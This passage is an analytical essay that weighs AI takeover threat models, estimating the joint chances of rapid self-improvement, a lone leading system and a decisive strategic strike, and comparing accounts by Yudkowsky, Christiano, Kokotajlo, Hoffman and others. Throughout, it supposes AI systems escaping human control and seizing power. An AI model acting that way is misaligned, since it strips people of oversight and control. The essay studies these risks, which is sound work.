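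These calculations treat the strong view as a single belief, but it combines the strong versions of four beliefs. For the strong view to have an even chance of being true, each belief would need about an 84% chance, given that the ones before it are true (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5). If the four were independent and each had an even chance, the strong view would have one chance in 16, and the joint chance of the three premises would be about 4%. Critics could then multiply the probabilities of the four beliefs as they did those of the premises, so defenders need a reason why the beliefs should be true or false together.

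Different facts seem to decide the four beliefs. How fast AI can improve AI depends on how quickly software improvements become harder to find, while how easily an AI could turn its ability into power depends partly on banks, armies and computer security. A government that tightened identity checks and secured its data centres would make it harder for an AI to gain power without changing how fast AI improves AI. The four beliefs probably aren't independent, though. An AI whose competence carried over easily to new tasks would probably be better at research, and power would be easier to gain if greater skill at hacking or persuasion brought large returns. But nothing suggests that one fact about intelligence settles all four.

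### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making almost any event look unlikely by splitting it into many steps and multiplying their probabilities. His example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), the blogger Jeff Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky's list of three mistakes and responds to it.

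The most important mistake is to multiply the wrong probabilities. The critic who got 0.125 used the original 50% at every stage, but each stage needs its probability given that all the earlier stages have happened. In the example above, rapid self-improvement starts with a 50% chance. If it happens, it is evidence for the strong view, whose probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the chance that no rival keeps pace rises from 0.5 to 0.68. If that happens too, the probability of the strong view rises to 0.94 and the chance of a decisive strike becomes about 0.76. Multiplying 0.5, 0.68 and 0.76 gives 0.26, the same as the calculation with a common cause.

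Yudkowsky added that people find it very hard to update their beliefs this much in response to events they only imagine. They picture Trump winning the first four stages but keep the beliefs about voters that made those victories seem unlikely.

The second mistake is to ignore other routes to the same result. The third is to list many stages and, because people dislike extreme numbers, give each a moderate probability. Three premises at 80% have a joint chance of about 51%. If a critic splits each into three steps and readers still give every step 80%, the joint chance falls to about 13%, although nothing about the scenario has changed.

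Yudkowsky had also used one of Kaufman's own estimates, about cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them), as an example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones and said so in a footnote. He saw only one main path from freezing to revival, so alternative routes would have added little. He agreed that it is hard to properly imagine several surprising things having already happened, and that people should therefore take such estimates less seriously.

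He still defended the method. Businesses use it to estimate how many people will complete every step towards a purchase, and he thought these estimates worked much better than guessing the total. This supports multiplying probabilities in general more than doing so for AI. A business can calculate the conditional probabilities it needs by counting how many of the people who reached each step went on to the next, but there is no record of takeoffs from which to calculate them for AI.

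Carlsmith's estimate for power-seeking AI correctly makes each of its six probabilities conditional on the earlier premises, whereas the critics' example for the fast takeover scenario incorrectly assumes independence.

*disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that people can inflate a probability by listing alternative routes to an outcome, just as they can shrink one by listing required steps. Suppose there are ten routes to an AI catastrophe, each with a 10% chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 65%. But suppose all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being true, and that each route independently has a 50% chance if it is true. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is just under 20%.

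Whether the accounts share one view of intelligence matters for the argument that there are many different accounts of AI catastrophe, so at least one is probably right. If they all depended on the strong view of intelligence, a good objection to that view would count against them all, and having many accounts would add little support. If the other accounts depend on the same cause that is said to make the fast takeover scenario more likely, defenders of AI risk arguments can't easily count them as independent reasons to worry.

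### Whether the strong view is enough for each premise

The figure of 0.8 in the worked example assumes that the strong view would make every premise likely. That view most directly supports rapid self-improvement. If r is above 1 and AI takes over all the research, progress accelerates until it nears a limit. But an r only slightly above 1 would take years to make a visible difference, and AI would have to manage the whole research process, including the open-ended parts it still does badly.

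Rapid improvement could also happen if the strong version of reinvestment returns were false. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes a hardware path in which AI designs better chips, the chips run more AI systems, and those systems design still better chips. This could cause an explosion in total ability even if no AI on a fixed stock of hardware became much more capable.

The lack of a comparable rival is harder to derive from any view of intelligence. In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Hoffman accepts for the sake of argument that an AI could improve itself rapidly, but points out that this produces a single leader only if self-improvement is the fastest route to progress. If an AI could improve faster by trading with the rest of the economy, its progress would be tied to everyone else's.

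He starts from Bostrom's ratio of effort to difficulty and then gives the AI a choice. It can spend its time improving its own software, or earn money and buy hardware:

I = f(S^a × H^b)

- I is the intelligence of the project's AI.
- S is its software, which the project has to develop itself.
- H is its hardware, which it buys.
- a and b are how much software and hardware each contribute.
- f is any function that rises when its input rises.

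The AI improves fastest if it devotes a share a/(a + b) of its effort to its own software and the rest to earning money for hardware. If software and hardware contribute equally, the split is even. The split stays the same when hardware gets cheaper or the AI's work becomes more valuable.

In the model, an AI can improve rapidly while depending on others. Suppose f leaves its input unchanged and a and b are both 0.6. Their sum exceeds 1, so the AI's progress accelerates as long as it keeps buying hardware. If it stopped trading and worked only on its software, the exponent would be 0.6 and its growth rate would fall over time. Its explosive improvement would therefore depend on the chip industry, which could sell the same chips to its rivals.

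Its lead would then depend on the software. Hoffman thinks a single winner is unlikely if projects share their algorithms or license them for a fee, since anyone could then assemble a leading AI whenever it was profitable. If projects keep their algorithms secret, the leader could at some point have a substantial advantage. The model is simple, with one AI per project and only two inputs, but the point about secrecy doesn't depend on those details. Whether a company can keep its algorithms secret depends on staff, spies and patents, and doesn't follow from the four beliefs about intelligence.

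Martin and Eth's model in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* also includes factors outside intelligence. Progress is more likely to stay with a few projects if the fixed costs of building advanced AI are high, and more likely to spread if AI systems can easily exchange what they have learned. But one link in the model supports the common-cause view. If improvements are hard to make at around human level, more separate breakthroughs probably remain, so the last one is less likely to cause a sudden jump. Easy improvements make a jump more likely, and the project that makes it will be ahead of all the others. The ease of improvement would then make both an explosion and a lone leader more likely.

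Suppose, in line with Hoffman's objection, that there is a 0.5 chance no rival keeps pace whether or not the strong view is true, because this depends mainly on secrecy. The other two premises keep their values of 0.8 if the view is true and 0.2 if it is false. Each premise still has a 50% chance overall, but the joint chance is 0.17 (half of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8, plus half of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2). That is closer to the 0.125 from simple multiplication than to the 0.26 from a common cause that affects all three.

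The decisive strike needs more than the strong version of conversion, because other people's AI could also be good at turning ability into power. But it may not need a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disputes a common view that in a gradual takeoff many projects share progress through trade and theft, and coalitions form against the leader. His "soft takeoff" is much the same as Christiano's slow one, so a one-year lead would be worth a lead of ten to a hundred years in the Industrial Revolution. However, a project's lead might shrink as everything speeds up, since its rivals would also have AI to help them copy and catch up.

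In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later called one of the essay's key arguments "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version. If the conclusion is right, a decisive lead is possible even where the strong version of reinvestment returns is false. That would make a decisive strike more likely, but it would also weaken the claim that one view of intelligence ties such a strike to rapid self-improvement.

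None of the four beliefs concerns what an AI wants. If the strong view is true and the leading system has the aims its makers intended, the result is a very powerful tool or ally. The probability of catastrophe therefore also depends on the chance that the system's aims are harmful, and the strong view gives no reason to think this chance is high or low.

### The beliefs each account needs

The table lists what each argument requires and which parts of the fast takeover scenario it keeps. As in the earlier tables, "none" under a belief means the argument doesn't require that belief.

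| Account | Reinvestment returns | Task returns | Transfer | Conversion | Parts of the scenario it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeover | Strong | Strong | Close to strong | Strong | All |
| Christiano, growth | Weak | Weak | Weak | None | None |
| Christiano, gradual loss of control | None | Weak | Weak | Weak | None |
| Christiano, sudden breakdown | None | Weak | Weak | Weak | A sudden move, by many systems |
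| Davidson | Weak | Weak | Close to strong | None | Fast improvement |
| Carlsmith | None | Slightly more than weak | Weak | Weak or strong | None |
| Karnofsky | None | Weak | Weak | Strong | Takeover, by many copies |
| Nintil | None | Weak | Weak | Strong | Takeover by one system, but slowly |
| Drexler | Weak | Weak | Weak | None, unless one user gets far ahead | None |
| Hanson | Weak | Weak | Weak | None | None |
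| Critch, slow story | None | Weak | Weak | Weak, perhaps strong at the end | None |
| Critch, fast story | Strong | Strong | Close to strong | Strong | Fast improvement and quick takeover |
| Kulveit and colleagues | None | Weak | Weak | Weak, perhaps strong at the end | None |
| Kasirzadeh | None | Weak | None | None | None |

If one view of intelligence lay behind all these accounts, the strong versions of the assumptions should appear together or not at all. They appear together in the fast takeover scenario and in Critch's fast story, but not in the other accounts. Karnofsky and Ricón need strong conversion but not reinvestment returns, while Davidson needs nearly strong transfer but not conversion. The table lists what the arguments need, which may be less than their authors believe, and the accounts aren't a random sample. But the table shows that someone can make a case for catastrophe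 with only one of the strong versions, or with none.

The only belief that every account needs is the weak version of task returns, that AI can match skilled people and do the work faster and more cheaply. Because Yudkowsky and Christiano both hold this belief, it can't explain why Yudkowsky expects a single winner and Christiano doesn't. It may explain why both of them worry, since AI that couldn't do skilled work would be no threat in either account. But it isn't enough to cause worry by itself, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to automate most cognitive tasks in the long run and still reject the scenarios in which it escapes human control.

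People's positions are also more mixed than we would expect if they had a single cause. Hanson and Drexler fit neither of Vinding's two models neatly, and Christiano accepts an intelligence explosion but rejects the lone leader. These three have written some of the most detailed work on takeoff, so they would be surprising exceptions if the strong view led people to accept all three premises.

### How opinions cluster

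The best evidence for the psychological claim would come from asking the same people about the four beliefs and the three premises. Suppose 500 people in a survey hold the strong view, and 400 of them accept rapid self-improvement and 400 accept the lone leader. If the strong view is the common cause, about 320 of the 500 should accept both (0.8 × 0.8 × 500). If 380 accept both, something besides the strong view links the two opinions. For example, people might infer a lone leader from rapid self-improvement.

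Existing surveys have asked different questions. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) describes an August 2020 survey sent to 135 researchers, most of them at leading organisations in AI safety and governance and some independent. Seventy-five (56%) replied. The purpose was to find out which catastrophic scenarios people in the field found most likely, partly to decide which ones needed more study. The results can show how opinion divides between scenarios, but not whether one view of intelligence causes the division, because the survey covered scenarios rather than beliefs about intelligence.

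The survey's sample would also make such a view hard to detect. Many people take jobs in AI safety because they already worry about AI, so the survey reached few people who think those worries are mistaken.

Older surveys reached a wider group. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Müller and Bostrom surveyed 550 people between 2012 and 2014, all with some claim to expertise in AI. People in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of existential catastrophe at around 20%, and those in ordinary technical research put it at around 7%. In 2016 and 2017, Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,634 experts, 5% of whom predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome. Experts who thought the question silly may have been less likely to reply to either survey.

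The gap between 20% and 7% shows that opinion about AI risk varies by field, but it has several possible explanations. Philosophers of AI may hold a stronger view of intelligence than engineers, they may have read more about superintelligence, or they may have chosen the field because they already found the subject alarming.

Oldenburg and colleagues argue most directly that people's view of intelligence shapes their view of AI risk. In their account, realists, who think one process underlies all intelligence, tend to see superintelligence as the main risk and look for general ways to align AI with human aims. Pluralists tend to see many separate risks in particular settings, such as biased software in criminal justice. Realists also tend to favour rules based on what a system can do, while pluralists tend to favour rules based on where people use it.

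They support this with examples of researchers who interpret the same results differently. After testing GPT-4, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues described it as an early version of artificial general intelligence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has quoted a comparison of such claims to a monkey that climbs a tree and thinks it is making progress towards the Moon.

These examples show that realism and concern about superintelligence can go together, but Oldenburg and colleagues don't measure how often they do. They also point out that some researchers worry about both superintelligence and present-day harms. Realism also differs from the strong view of intelligence, because a realist could believe that one process underlies all intelligence and still think that further improvements quickly become too hard to be worth making.

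Narayanan and Kapoor describe a different kind of connection. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that a worldview consists of assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, predictions and possibly values, which reinforce one another and form a "tight bundle". They think that a middle position between their view and AI 2027's risks being inconsistent, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong.

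If they are right, people's opinions should cluster, but not because of a common cause in Reichenbach's sense. Beliefs that strengthen one another can go together without any single belief underneath them, much as separate mental abilities might strengthen one another during childhood. Narayanan and Kapoor also give a reason to think that the beliefs are less closely connected than this. Their case that AI will change the economy slowly has little in common with their case that people can control AI, and they say that a person can coherently accept one and reject the other. They found that many readers were particularly persuaded by their economic arguments.

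### Beliefs about how technology spreads

The disagreement may depend less on views of intelligence than on views of technology in general. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it differ mainly in how they understand history and technological change. They identify three underlying questions: whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how far ahead people can sensibly predict technology, and what path technology follows over the long term.

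For example, the computer scientist and science fiction writer Vinge wrote in 1983 that the technological singularity, a point after which progress would become too fast to foresee, was more certain than the technical processes that would bring it about. The inventor Ray Kurzweil based a similar conclusion on a supposed law of history, in which each technology improves quickly and then levels off, but a new one takes over and improves faster, so the overall trend keeps accelerating. He traced this pattern back to the Big Bang. Someone who accepts Kurzweil's law can expect explosive progress in AI without any opinion about r, transfer or conversion.

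These beliefs could explain part of the disagreement about rapid progress, but they are a weaker explanation of why people expect a takeover. Fisher and Severini's "transformationalists" include people who think AI will be a great blessing as well as people who fear extinction. Kurzweil expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s, a scenario with no lone leader or decisive strike. Fisher and Severini rely on published arguments, so they, like Oldenburg and colleagues, don't measure how strongly the beliefs are correlated.

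The best test of this explanation so far is a conversation between the two sides. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The workshop led to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by the AI 2027 forecasters and Narayanan and Kapoor, which Asterisk published in November 2025.

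Both sides agree that AI is a normal technology until developers build what the statement calls strong AGI, systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They agree that if such systems arrived within the next decade, the result would not be normal. They think it possible that AI will match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and might still fail in 2029 at simple tasks such as booking a flight. They also agree that nobody has solved the problem of giving AI the aims its makers want, that AI should not control critical systems on its own, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

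The two accounts disagree about how AI gets from benchmark scores to strong AGI. The AI 2027 forecasters expect progress to speed up dramatically once AI can do all the work of AI research, and their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't build strong AGI in the laboratory because it would need feedback from the real world, which takes time to collect. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

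This dispute is partly about how technology spreads and partly about intelligence. A system that learns more efficiently needs less real-world experience, so one that needed ten examples of a task where today's systems need ten thousand would face a much lower barrier. However well it learned, companies would still have to reorganise and regulators would still have to approve the result.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the main limits lie outside AI systems, so they don't see self-improvement as their point of disagreement with Alexander, who helped write AI 2027 and treats self-improvement as central. But they acknowledge in their newsletter that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI achieved self-improvement. So evidence about reinvestment returns would change their minds somewhat, even though it isn't the basis of their argument.

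Both sides agree that alignment is unsolved, which can explain why both want precautions but not why they disagree about takeover. AI 2027 expects methods of control other than alignment to fail as AI becomes more superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor think control without alignment isn't particularly hard. They disagree about whether greater intelligence would let AI overcome human control, and people who agreed about how fast technology spreads could still disagree about that.

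### Shared books and colleagues

People may also hold two beliefs together because they learned them together. English words that start with "f" often have Spanish counterparts that start with "p", such as "father" and "padre", or "fish" and "pez". This is because both languages descend from one in which these words began with the same consonant, not because either language took the pattern from the other. Similarly, two people may both believe in rapid self-improvement and a lone leader because they read the same book, not because they inferred one belief from the other.

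Fisher and Severini trace such a line of descent. The historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal extraction kept doubling, and he later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. The mathematician John von Neumann is said to have remarked in the 1950s that technology was progressing ever faster. Vinge added the claim that people would do anything to be the first to build superintelligent machines. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* then greatly influenced what powerful people thought about the danger. Fisher and Severini suspect that assumptions from this tradition survive even among writers who avoid its language.

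If reading were the main cause, whether people hold the premises together should depend more on which works they have read than on how the premises are logically connected. Good's paper slightly supports this, because it describes an intelligence explosion but no lone system that seizes power, whereas readers of Bostrom's book met all three premises in one place. But one writer's omission is weak evidence, since Good may have been interested in something else.

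Shared reading doesn't reliably produce agreement either. Hanson and Yudkowsky answered each other's arguments at length in 2008, as did Christiano and Yudkowsky in 2021, and both pairs still disagreed about whether one system would get far ahead.
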